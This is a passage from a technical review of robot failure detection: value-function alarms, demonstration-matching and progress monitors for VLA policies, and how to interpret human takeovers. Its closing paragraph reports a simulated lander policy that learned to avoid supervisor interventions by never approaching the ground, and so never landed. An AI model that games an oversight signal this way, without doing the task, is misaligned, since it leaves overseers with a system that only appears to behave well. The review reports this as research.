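Francis-Meretzki and colleagues brought this approach to VLA models. They used temporal-difference learning, which trains each prediction toward the prediction at the next step, and only the last one toward the actual outcome. The next step's prediction already draws on many similar rollouts, so it is a steadier target than the final result copied to every step, which is a noisy label early in a long task. In tests with several VLA models, this gave more accurate success probabilities than conventional training. It also improved early failure detection, both in simulation and on recorded rollouts from a real arm. The training rollouts come from the policy alone, so there are no takeovers to account for.

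That question does arise for the robotics company Physical Intelligence, whose policy learns from both autonomous rollouts and human corrections. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train a value function whose language-model backbone has 670 million parameters. Each step has a reward of −1, a successful ending adds no penalty, and a failed ending adds a large one. The value is therefore minus the expected number of steps to success, lowered by the chance of failure and rescaled to lie between −1 and 0. The policy then learns to prefer actions that lead to higher values than expected. For folding varied laundry and making espresso, training on data collected on the robot roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour.

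Amin and colleagues always mark human corrections as good actions for the policy to copy, although they concede that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections. Their value function learns from complete episodes, including those in which a person stepped in, and doesn't treat a takeover as a failure. If the rescue works and the episode counts as a success, the steps before the takeover are also credited with that success. This is the wrong training signal for an alarm, because the robot needed help at those steps.

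The average value also combines the time left with the risk of failure. Suppose −1 means certain failure and a task lasts at most 1,000 steps. A robot that is sure to finish in 300 steps has a value of −0.3, and so does a robot that is 100 steps from finishing but has a 22% chance of failing. The network outputs a probability for each of 201 value levels, so a monitor might be able to separate the two cases, but Amin and colleagues didn't test such a monitor. They show plots in which the value drops when the robot makes a mistake, but report no miss rate, false alarm rate or warning time.

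*ROVE* (2026), a project by XPENG Robotics and three universities, treats takeovers very differently. Its humanoid robot puts bread in a toaster and erases a whiteboard. A person in motion-capture gear takes over when failure looks likely, but needs time to match the robot's pose and may hesitate or pull the hand back. The researchers therefore split each takeover into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage, and apply a penalty of 500 at the boundary between them. Autonomous failures get the same penalty. The method is thus partly a takeover-labelling scheme, because it counts an operator's decision to step in as a robot failure.

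Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50%. With 20 trials per setting, the difference is three trials. Over three rounds with the penalty in its usual place, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% with the toaster.

The value estimate in *ROVE* is also deliberately optimistic. Training weights errors by 0.7 when the target is above the current estimate and by 0.3 when it is below. If a state leads equally often to outcomes worth 0 and −1, the average is −0.5 but this rule gives −0.3, so a 50% chance of failure looks like 30%. Optimism helps a policy learn from the best recoveries in uneven data, but an alarm built on the same estimate would understate the danger. The researchers compare value curves on example rollouts but, like Amin and colleagues, don't test the estimate as an alarm.

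A convincing curve is weak evidence that an alarm would work. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) treats judging finished rollouts and judging progress during a rollout as separate abilities. One model it covers, RoboReward, is good at sorting completed rollouts but worst at detecting when a robot is undoing its progress.

### The price of a failure and the drifting score

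Liu and colleagues object that a deployed robot shouldn't have to fail to learn to recognize failure. One reply is to let it fail in simulation, where dropping an object does no damage. But Gokmen and colleagues point out that most policies perform much better in simulation than in reality, so a predictor trained there may get few examples of the failures that matter.

Another reply is that many real failures do little harm. A badly folded shirt wastes a minute and requires a reset. Amin and colleagues collected 300 shirt-folding rollouts on four robots in each of two rounds, without any human corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes fleets of up to 96 robots that improve from their own experience without additional expert actions. Waiting for the outcome is reasonable on tasks like these.

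Letting a failure run to completion is harder to justify when the robot is holding part of an espresso machine over a hard floor. People will interrupt the most expensive failures if they can, so a collection of completed failures will tend to contain the harmless ones. A working alarm adds to this problem because, as *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) points out in a study of monitors that keep learning after deployment, stopping a rollout hides its outcome. A better alarm therefore leaves fewer completed failures for training the next one.

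Liu and colleagues also objected that ThriftyDAgger's Q-value rises during a task, so a fixed threshold doesn't work. Discounting alone can cause this rise. With γ = 0.99, a robot certain to succeed in 100 steps has a risk of 0.63, while a robot one step from the goal with an even chance of failing has a risk of about 0.5. Any fixed threshold low enough to flag the second robot also flags the first.

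Removing the discount gets rid of this source of drift. If every rollout has a time limit, the true chance of success stays level on average, because its rises in successful rollouts balance its falls in failed ones. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues define their value function this way.

Another remedy is a threshold that changes with time. The designer compares each score with the scores of successful rollouts at the same step, so a risk of 0.34 is normal while the reliable robot in the table is reaching, but alarming by the time it should be aligning the ring. However, elapsed time is a poor guide to progress. A slow robot that is still grasping at the fourth step has a risk of 0.27, when 0.10 is normal, and may set off a false alarm. A monitor that scales time by the length of the task also has to know that length. On real robot data, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* used the length of the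 longest recorded run of each task, which a robot in live use wouldn't have in advance.

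## The case for monitors that need no failure labels

Labels from takeovers and completed failures become outdated when the policy changes, and takeover labels also reflect one operator's judgement. The labels don't transfer to other tasks either. For example, a predictor trained on crooked gears is little help in predicting failures at folding towels.

Success is easier to describe than failure. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, show one policy failing in six different ways when trying to put a square on a peg. The square slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed on the peg at one of three wrong tilts, or never left the table. A monitor that learns what success looks like doesn't need examples of all six. It can also be used right away, because the demonstrations that trained the policy are successes.

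Li and colleagues want their monitor not only to stay fixed while the policy changes, but also to work without access to the policy's internals and to move to a new task without new training. Comparing the robot with its own past successes doesn't meet all three goals, because those successes also come from one task and often from one policy. Task progress, by contrast, means the same thing whichever policy controls the robot.

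### Consistent plans and familiar views

The monitoring method in Agia's dissertation is Sentinel, which Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. It runs two checks in parallel. The first, called STAC, applies to the many policies that plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few, and then plan again, so that consecutive plans overlap. STAC samples many possible plans each time and measures how far their distribution has shifted over the shared steps. A policy may reasonably pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but one that keeps switching between the two is likely to fail. STAC adds up the shifts and raises an alarm when the total exceeds, for instance, 95% of the totals from successful rollouts.

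The second check catches robots that are consistently wrong, such as one that puts an object in the wrong place. A general-purpose vision-language model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is failing. It takes an average of 14 seconds to answer, so it suits only slow failures.

Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on a real robot pushing a chair, with ten successful and ten failed rollouts. STAC detected eight of the failures, the vision-language model detected nine, and together they detected all ten with one false alarm. A separate test in simulation showed that novelty detectors, which flag inputs unlike their reference data, can raise alarms when a robot is succeeding. Two robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and they succeeded in 41% of rollouts. Three monitors that measured the novelty of camera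 images raised an alarm in every successful rollout, while STAC raised no alarm in 93% of them.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless got good results from a novelty detector, logpZO. They train a network on successful rollouts to transform each observation into noise that follows a standard bell curve. Unfamiliar observations tend to land further from the centre of the curve, so the score is the squared distance from the centre. Unlike STAC's, the threshold changes with time. In simulation, logpZO ranked first more often than STAC, which Xu and colleagues ran without its accompanying vision-language model. logpZO was also about 40 times faster than STAC.

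Xu and colleagues compared several scores of this kind. The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failed rollouts that trigger an alarm and the share of successful rollouts that don't. A detector that always sounds the alarm gets 50%. The false alarms returned when conditions changed. On the real robots, the researchers crumpled a towel before the robot folded it, or swapped a white cleaning towel for a green one. With thresholds set under normal conditions, most of the scores flagged nearly every rollout in some of these settings. The researchers note that even the successful rollouts there were often slow and jerky, and perhaps deserved a warning. Thresholds set on successful rollouts from the changed setting worked better, but someone has to collect those rollouts first.

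### FLOAT: matching a rollout to demonstrations

Yu and colleagues also compare the robot's behavior with successful demonstrations, but over whole rollouts instead of single moments. Their detector, FLOAT, is part of ARMADA, the system in which idle operators respond to a queue of robots. FLOAT compares the policy's embeddings of every step in the rollout so far with its embeddings of every step in the demonstrations. It measures the mismatch with optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement of a quantity into another.

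Suppose a demonstration has m steps and the rollout has n. Each demonstration step holds 1/m of the total weight, and each rollout step must receive 1/n. Moving weight from demonstration step i to rollout step j costs c(i, j) per unit, where c is the distance between the two embeddings. Optimal transport chooses the amounts μᵢⱼ that minimise

Σᵢⱼ μᵢⱼ c(i, j).

The paper defines c as cosine similarity, which is highest when two embeddings match. Minimising c would then pair the least similar steps, so c must be a distance, such as one minus the similarity.

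A demonstration might have two steps, gripping a mug and hanging it on a holder. In a good rollout, each step is at distance 0.1 from its counterpart and 0.8 from the other step. The plan with the lowest average distance pairs each step with its counterpart, which gives ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.1. If the mug instead ends up on the table, at distance 0.7 from both demonstration steps, the average rises to ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.4. FLOAT repeats this for every demonstration and keeps the lowest average, so the robot may follow any demonstrated way of doing the task.

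The threshold is the (1 − δ) quantile of the costs of successful rollouts. With δ = 0.05, only 5% of past successes would exceed it. People then correct the threshold by reporting missed failures and false alarms. As printed, the rule lowers δ after a miss, which would raise the threshold from the 95th percentile to, say, the 96th, so the detector would raise fewer alarms and miss more failures. After a false alarm, the rule raises δ, which would lower the threshold and cause more false alarms. The printed signs are probably a mistake, since the sensible rule raises δ after a miss and lowers it after a false alarm.

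With either sign, the detector still depends on people to judge which rollouts succeeded and when an alarm was wrong, although this is much less work than labelling the moments of failure.

Yu and colleagues tested FLOAT on four real tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. Each policy started from 50 demonstrations and went through three stages of rollouts, with retraining in between. Every stage had 30 rollouts to calibrate the detector and 30 to test it with the threshold frozen. They report an average balanced accuracy of nearly 95%, over 20% better than STAC and logpZO.

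Their other results make that average look slightly high. A later comparison gives FLOAT 94.5% on the marbles and 80.2% on the mug, so even perfect scores on the other two tasks would bring the average to only 93.7%, though the two sets of figures may come from different rollouts. The same comparison supports matching whole rollouts. A detector that measured the current embedding's distance from its 50 nearest neighbours in the demonstrations scored 64.9% on the marbles and a near-chance 51.5% on the mug. Yu and colleagues explain that a single odd moment can cause such a detector to err, whereas FLOAT responds to a lasting departure from the demonstrations.

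They also report a weighted accuracy, in the form that Xu and colleagues define it:

β × TPR + (1 − β) × TNR,

where TPR is the share of failures caught, TNR is the share of successes without an alarm, and β is the share of rollouts that succeeded. The measure is meant to reflect the true mix of successes and failures, but the weights look reversed. Suppose 90 of 100 rollouts succeed, and a detector catches five of the ten failures without any false alarm. It has judged 95 rollouts correctly, yet the formula gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Swapping the weights gives 0.95. The printed version emphasises whichever outcome is rarer, which may be useful when failures are rare, but it can't be read as the share of correct judgements.

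When FLOAT raises an alarm, ARMADA moves the robot back along its path to the latest step at which the cost was at most a fifth of its current value. A person restores the scene, for instance by standing a fallen mug upright, and then demonstrates the rest of the task. Over the three stages, the success rate rose by an average of 25.9 percentage points, more than four times the gain from the 2022 system of Liu and colleagues, which needs a person to watch constantly. The rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for the earlier system. Much of this benefit comes from the rewinding, since progress was noticeably slower without it, so the comparison is better evidence for the whole system than for its alarm.

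FLOAT's errors follow from its design. In one false alarm, the robot took unusually long to grasp the mug but eventually hung it. If half of a rollout's steps show grasping but only a fifth of the demonstration's do, the extra grasping steps must be matched with demonstration steps that look different, which raises the matching cost. FLOAT can also be slow to detect a small early mistake. It is tied to its task and policy because it needs demonstrations of the task and uses the policy's embeddings. Yu and colleagues suggest developing progress estimators that transfer across tasks and hardware.

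### Reward-DAgger: watching for drops and stalls

Li and colleagues built such a monitor in *Reward-DAgger* (October 2026). It uses Robometer, a progress model with four billion parameters (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). Given a video and a written instruction, Robometer estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor looks for sudden drops in the estimates, which suggest that the robot has undone its own work, for instance by dropping an object, and for long stretches without a rise, which suggest that it is stuck.

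Both tests use Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently a series rises or falls. It replaces each value with its rank, from 1 for the lowest, and compares the ranks with the order in time. For n different values,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a value's position in time and its rank. A steady rise gives +1, a steady fall gives −1, and a series with no trend gives a value near 0. Here is a window of six estimates from a robot that is losing its grip:

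| Position in time | Progress estimate | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 6 | −5 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

The squares add up to 68, so ρ = 1 − 408/210 = −0.94, which meets the drop test's requirement that ρ be below −0.9. But ranks don't reflect the size of a change. The estimates 0.620, 0.618, 0.619, 0.615, 0.612 and 0.610 have the same ranks, although the differences between them may be only noise. The test therefore also requires the latest estimate to be at least 0.05 below the highest in the window. The drop is 0.21 in the first window and 0.01 in the second, so only the first sets off the alarm.

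The stall test raises an alarm when ρ is below 0. A robot that keeps missing its grasp might produce the estimates 0.50, 0.53, 0.49, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.51, which give a ρ of −0.2 and so trigger the alarm. The real windows are much longer, with 75 estimates for drops and 225 for stalls. Neither test runs until its window is full, so the monitor cannot report a stall early in a rollout.

Li and colleagues evaluated the alarm on four tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation. They collected 200 rollouts per task, used 50 to train two of the learned baselines, logpZO and a detector from *SAFE*, and tested every method on the other 150. ThriftyDAgger's networks had already trained on more data over three deployment rounds. With its best settings, the progress monitor reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96 on every task, and no baseline matched it consistently. Fifty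 rollouts is not much data for a learned detector, so the gap might narrow with more.

A high balanced accuracy is also easier to reach than it sounds, because a successful rollout ends when the task is done, while a failed one runs to the time limit. A timer set slightly longer than the slowest success would score 1.0 without any data from the robot. A monitor's usefulness therefore depends on how early it raises the alarm at a given accuracy. At a balanced accuracy of 0.95, the progress monitor raised its alarm after 30% to 45% of the time limit on average, depending on the task. On one task, lowering the required accuracy to 0.80 moved the average alarm from 39% to 18% of the time limit. Replacing the correlations with a simple threshold on lost progress delayed the alarm in 14 of 16 comparisons.

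The monitor still uses some failure labels. For this test, Li and colleagues chose its settings from 3,600 combinations, using rollouts already marked as successes or failures. Robometer was trained on over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. The failures have no step-by-step labels. During training, the model compares a failure with a success at the same task and learns which is better. It also trains on successful videos played partly in reverse, to learn what undoing progress looks like.

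When Liang and colleagues left failures out of the training data, the average difference between the model's final scores for successes and failures fell from 0.32 to 0.24 in unfamiliar scenes. The claim for progress models is therefore only that a new robot's own failures aren't needed, because the training data already includes failures from other robots.

### Moving the settings to new tasks and real robots

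If a monitor needed different settings for every task, someone would still have to collect and label rollouts for each task. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether settings chosen on some tasks (the source tasks) work on others. They considered only settings with close to the best balanced accuracy on every source task, and chose the ones that raised the alarm earliest on average.

Settings chosen on a single task did not transfer reliably. In the worst case, the alarm on a new task came 53% later than with that task's own best settings at the same accuracy. Choosing settings on three tasks together, while allowing a loss of two points of accuracy on each, worked much better. On the fourth task, balanced accuracy was unchanged on average and the alarm came 7% later.

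Two further tasks played no part in the selection. Settings chosen on the other four lost 1.3 points on one of these tasks and gained 0.4 on the other, with alarms 2% to 3% later. The choice of source tasks still matters, since leaving out one of the four reduced the result on one of the held-out tasks by 11 points. The settings did transfer, but this was a fairly narrow test, because all six tasks come from the same benchmark and Robometer's training data include simulated recordings from LIBERO.

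In the real-robot trials, Li and colleagues used the simulation settings unchanged on a Franka arm driven by a pretrained VLA model. When the alarm sounded during data collection, a person took over and finished the rollout, and the policy then learned from these corrections. The table shows the autonomous success rate, in percent, before training and after two rounds. Diff-DAgger, the third method, calls for help when the policy is uncertain about its proposed action.

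| Task | Before training | Progress monitor | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one block on another | 65 | 80 | 55 | 70 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35 | 45 | 50 | 30 |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75 | 90 | 80 | 80 |

The progress monitor led or tied on three of the four tasks. Each figure comes from 20 rollouts, so a five-point gap is a difference of one rollout. The basket task is the most informative because Robometer's training data included close examples of the other three.

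Li and colleagues also report return on human effort (ROHE), which divides the combined success rate by one plus the share of rollouts in which a person steps in. If 18 of 20 rollouts succeed and a person steps in during 5 of the 20, ROHE is 0.9/1.25 = 0.72. The progress monitor had the highest score in 9 of 12 comparisons, partly because the rival methods often interrupted rollouts that were going well. An annotator counted a rescue as a success if they judged that the situation was still recoverable when the alarm sounded, but nobody carried out the rescues.

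Li and colleagues left logpZO and *SAFE* out of these trials because both go stale and need fresh rollouts after every policy update, and 20 rollouts were too few to set their thresholds reliably. logpZO has this problem even though it uses no failure data, so a monitor that needs no failure labels may still need retraining. Of the monitors described here, only the progress monitor was tested through several policy updates with its settings fixed.

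Li and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor reacts to evidence of failure instead of predicting it, and that a robot may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before the stall test responds. This delay matters little when a person could still step in and finish the job, but it matters a great deal if another attempt breaks something.

### Errors the camera cannot see

A gear sliding onto its shaft and a gear jammed against the rim can look almost identical. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) observes that a robot's hand can reach the right object while its grip, the friction or the force is wrong. Liang and colleagues concede that Robometer has no direct access to contact forces or grasp stability, and may miss failures caused by either until those failures become visible. Their tests suggest that subtle failures are hard to detect in general. They measured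 failure detection without task-specific training using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Robometer averaged 0.81 over seven tasks but scored only 0.58 on folding a towel.

FLOAT may have a related blind spot because it relies on the same policy's embeddings. After retraining, many of the remaining failures came from the policy's errors in estimating how the mug was turned or how deeply the gripper held it. If the embeddings barely change with the mug's rotation, the detector will have little basis for distinguishing a badly turned mug from a good one. That could help explain why the mug was the harder of the two tasks with detailed results, although Yu and colleagues did not test this.

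Defenders of progress monitoring can reply that most contact errors show up eventually. A jammed gear stops moving, the progress estimate levels off, and the stall test raises an alarm. This is good enough if the robot presses gently, but if it presses hard, the gear may be damaged before 225 estimates have accumulated. Predictors trained on takeovers or outcomes have the same problem when they use the same cameras. But they can learn small visual cues specific to the task, such as a gear sitting a millimetre too high, which a general model is less likely to have learned.

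Touch sensors address the problem more directly. *CoTacWAM* (2026) describes a robot that measures forces at its grippers while it inserts parts. A single spike in force is not enough to identify a failure, because a part meets strong resistance both when it seats properly and when it hits an obstruction. The robot's detector therefore uses the recent history of force and movement, and confirms a failure only when its score stays high for some time. But its developers trained it on contact events that people had labelled for each task, so it still requires the work that label-free monitoring was supposed to avoid. A novelty detector could instead learn the forces of successful insertions. Xu and colleagues suggest adding sound or touch to their novelty detector, but they have not yet tested this.

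## What a human takeover records

When an operator takes over the gear-inserting arm, the log records when it happened but not why. The gear may already be crooked in the gripper, which is a bad state. It may be straight while the arm starts to push it sideways, which is a bad action. The arm may have nudged the shaft for ten seconds without making progress. Or nothing may be wrong yet, and the operator takes over because they remember that this policy dropped the last two gears.

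Each reason for a takeover needs a different label. A bad action occupies one or two steps, and a predictor can recognise it in advance only if its input includes the robot's command. A bad state is bad whether the robot or the operator has control. Slow progress isn't visible in a single image, so the predictor needs a history. An operator's expectation may not correspond to anything in the robot's data.

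Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, assumed that a takeover could reflect the state, the action or both, and turned it into a constraint on the policy's value function. According to the summary in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), they divide a drive into good states, where there is no takeover, and bad states, which run from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the person hands back control. Most of the steps under human control therefore count as bad, whereas Liu and colleagues put them in a separate class.

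*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) offers another interpretation, in which takeovers mark the hard parts of a task. People tend to step in when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, such as lining up a gear with its shaft, and hand back control once the robot is through. A predictor trained on these takeovers might raise an alarm at the shaft every time, even after the policy has learned to line up the gear.

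### Poor actions and low expectations

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, put the bad-action reading into a formula. They suppose that the person compares the robot's action with the one they would take themselves, using a reference Q-function, Q_ref. The probability of a takeover in state s is

β if Q_ref(s, a_person) > Q_ref(s, a_robot) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

Here δ is the person's tolerance, and β is close to 1, such as 0.95. Suppose the arm is about to push a gear sideways, an action worth 0.70, while the person's own action is worth 0.90. With δ = 0.1, the person takes over with 95% probability. With δ = 0.3, they probably let the robot continue. Under this rule, the person also has a 5% chance of taking over unprompted at every step where the robot is doing well.

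This model separates the person's judgement about when to step in from their skill at correcting the robot, because it is often easier to see a mistake than to correct it well. Luo and colleagues therefore train the policy on the decision to step in, with a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 elsewhere. The resulting value function in effect predicts takeovers, since it estimates the discounted number of future ones.

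In simulation, Luo and colleagues trained a walking robot under a supervisor whose control scored about 20 on a scale where a good controller scores 100. The robot reached 103 when takeovers followed the rule and 19 when they came at random. The timing of takeovers can therefore be very informative even when the corrections are poor, provided people follow the rule. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real people may not. When a person supervised a real robot arm, the arm learned to insert a peg in every test attempt after about 20 minutes, but this doesn't show which rule the person was following.

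One difficulty is that the person can't see the robot's next command before the arm carries it out. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, therefore replace the robot's actual action with the one the person expects. If a_h is the action the person would take, the probability of a takeover is

Φ( Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c ),

where E averages over the actions a′ that the person thinks the robot might take, and c is the effort of stepping in. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is known as a probit model. To get the overall probability, Korkmaz and Bıyık average over the actions the person might choose.

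Suppose the operator's action is worth 5, the operator expects the robot's action to be worth 3, and c is 1. The probability of a takeover is then Φ(1), or 84%. If the operator trusts the robot more and expects its action to be worth 4.5, the probability falls to Φ(−0.5), or 31%. The scene and the robot's real intention are the same in both cases, so a label based on the takeover would differ only because of the operator's opinion. A controller that is harder to use also lowers the probability, by raising c. If c is 3 and the operator expects the robot's action to be worth 3, the probability is Φ(−1), or 16%.

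Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a real arm putting a block through a matching hole. Each person first watched three attempts to learn what the robot could do. The model predicted takeovers better than a plain neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no takeover. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from modeling expectations, because the model also includes an estimate of how the person would act. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model assumes people's expectations are accurate, and that it uses only the current state, although people may watch a problem develop before they act.

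*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that expectations matter. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes into holes, and pushed the arm by hand when they thought it needed correcting. The researchers had programmed every motion in advance, so they knew which attempts would have succeeded without correction. They set one version of the robot to succeed in 75% of attempts and another in 25%.

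People corrected about 10% of the good attempts by the competent robot, but only 2% of those by the incompetent one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a robot that usually does well, and step in at the first sign that it may fall short. The trust example above would predict the opposite, so expectations can make takeovers either more or less likely.

The effect on labels is larger than it looks from the percentages. In 64 attempts, the competent robot had 48 planned successes and 16 planned failures, which works out at about five needless corrections and about fifteen necessary ones. Roughly a quarter of the corrections would therefore be false failure labels, compared with less than 1% for the incompetent robot. However, the rate of needless corrections varied widely between people, and a few participants may account for much of the difference.

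### Progress over the last few steps

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, argue that people respond more to how the task has been going than to the robot's current action. They recruited eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks, which gave 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. The participants watched two camera views and took over with a small desktop controller.

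The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task to judge the robot's behaviour, with value functions Q\* and V\*. Only success earns a reward, so V\*(s) is roughly γⁿ, where n is the number of steps an ideal policy would still need from state s. V\* is therefore close to 1 when the robot is near its goal.

They first compared the robot's action with the best available one, using the ratio Q\*(s, a_robot) / Q\*(s, a_best). This ratio was nearly the same at takeovers as elsewhere. The change in V\* over the preceding steps separated the two much better, because takeovers tended to follow a plateau or a fall in value. The pattern held for all eight people and all three tasks. In the resulting model, the probability of a takeover at step t is

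p₁ if V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and a lower p₀ otherwise.

The two rules are closer than they look. In a task without randomness, and before the goal is reached, the definitions of Q\* and V\* imply that

V\*(sₜ) = V\*(sₜ₋ₖ) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ) / γᵏ,

where each q is the action ratio at one of the k steps. Progress is thus the accumulated quality of recent actions. With γ = 0.99, nine perfect actions raise a value of 0.60 to 0.66. Nine actions with a ratio of 0.98 lower it to 0.55, although each one looks almost perfect by itself. A single bad action can also leave a fall in value behind it, which is still visible when the operator reacts a moment later. Poor actions may well be the cause of most takeovers, then, even if the action at the moment of takeover looks ordinary.

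Teegavarapu and colleagues chose the values of k and δ that best matched the human data, k = 9 and δ = −0.158. Because the threshold is negative, a plateau isn't enough to count as poor progress. If a robot's value is 0.60, about 51 steps from the goal, it would have to fall to 0.44, about 81 steps away, within nine steps. This looks more like dropping an object than getting stuck, so the fitted rule is narrower than the paper's summary that people intervene when progress stalls. The rule is closer to the drop test in Li and colleagues' progress monitor than to the stall test.

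The table shows how well three rules predicted takeovers in held-out human data. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the rule predicted.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses at the observed takeover rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Poor current action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Poor recent progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |

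The progress rule is the best of the three, with twice the precision of guessing. But more than four out of five of its predictions were wrong, and it missed about 40% of takeovers. The model leaves out most of what determines exactly when a person takes over. The researchers chose k and δ on held-out human data, and it is unclear whether the table uses the same data.

In a second test, four people supervised six learning methods on two tasks. The progress model, used as a simulated supervisor, ranked the methods in the same order as the people did, but the action rule did not. This makes the model useful for comparing methods in simulation, but the result is weaker evidence of what any single takeover means.

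The quality of the corrections is harder to reconcile with the bad-action reading. If people take over because they have a better action, theirs should usually score higher than the robot's, but it did so in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. After the average human correction, the ideal policy would have needed 3.16 times as many steps as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from the goal. Some of these people may have seen a real problem but handled it clumsily, which is consistent with Luo and colleagues' distinction between judgement and skill.

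All of these scores depend on learned value functions. The arm could often grasp an object from the left or the right, and a person might choose the side that the reference policy rarely used. Q\* may then be too low for a good correction. An error in V\* could also make ordinary movement look like a setback.

The study is also small, and the instructions may have influenced the result. Teegavarapu and colleagues trained participants in a protocol for stepping in, and report that participants stepped in when the robot seemed unsuccessful or was making "insufficient progress". If the instructions used similar words, people who followed them would produce takeovers linked to progress. Repeating the study with neutral instructions would show whether the wording caused the link.

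Participants' accounts in two studies of robots exploring unknown areas support the view that people take over when a robot seems to stop making progress. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), participants said they relied mainly on seeing the robot stop, slow down or return to places it had already explored. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) found similar cues among 27 people who supervised a simulated robot in four tunnels. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time.

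The tunnel study also shows how much takeovers depend on the operator. Everyone watched the same recording of each tunnel until they stepped in, so differences in timing within a tunnel came entirely from the participants. Novices stepped in earlier than more experienced participants, who gave the robot longer to recover. The published sums of squares imply that the choice of tunnel accounts for about 30% of the variation in timing and expertise for 7%. Most of the rest comes from other differences between people and from chance. The most experienced group had only five participants, but a larger group would not change the main finding that the same robot behaviour can lead one person to take over and another not to.

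### The outcome that nobody sees

A takeover hides what the policy would have done if it had kept control, so a successful rescue doesn't prove that the robot needed one.

Suppose the operator takes over in 30 of 100 gear insertions, and 5 of the other 70 fail. The policy's own failure rate is then between 5%, if it would have recovered in all 30 takeover cases, and 35%, if it would have recovered in none. More rollouts of the same kind make the estimates of both limits more precise but don't narrow the range. Only an assumption about the operator's judgement, or some way of seeing what would have happened without the takeover, can narrow it.

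In the tunnel study, Jiang and colleagues simulated the rest of each mission both with and without the person's instruction. Human help generally increased the area explored in three of the tunnels, but in the fourth, the robot did better alone. Novices' interventions brought no statistically significant gain over leaving the robot alone. Exploring less of a tunnel isn't the same as failing, but labeling every takeover as a failure would have included many cases in which stepping in brought no benefit.

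Developers of self-driving cars faced this problem early. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulations of what would have happened if the driving system had stayed engaged. Each simulation starts from the recorded behaviour of the car and the traffic around it, which makes it more realistic than an invented scene. The result still depends on a model of how other road users would have reacted.

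*RESCUE* (2026) extends the idea to robots with vision-language-action policies. The researchers save the complete state of the robot and policy at several points in a rollout, then restore each saved state and try different interventions from it to estimate the chance of completing the task with each intervention.

Replays of this kind can show that many plausible rescues were unnecessary. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) studies a mobile robot that follows rules learned from a language model acting as supervisor. When the researchers replayed episodes without the recovery actions these rules had ordered, only 37% to 41% of the recoveries proved necessary. Many of the others were waits behind pedestrians who would have cleared the route anyway. Scripted recoveries, which began only after a failure test had fired, were necessary 67% of the time. These percentages can't be applied to human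 takeovers because the supervisor wasn't a person.

An attempt with a real gear is harder to replay. The grip, contact and friction on the bench would have to be the same as before, and small differences in any of them can determine whether the gear jams.

The absence of a takeover is ambiguous too. In the study by Wang and colleagues, people stood next to the arm with nothing else to do, yet they failed to correct between 3% and 11% of the attempts that were going to fail, depending on the version of the robot. An operator who looks up only when a monitor alerts them will probably miss more.

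Some poor behaviour gives people no reason to step in. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stops it when it descends too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground, so it never triggered a takeover but also never landed.

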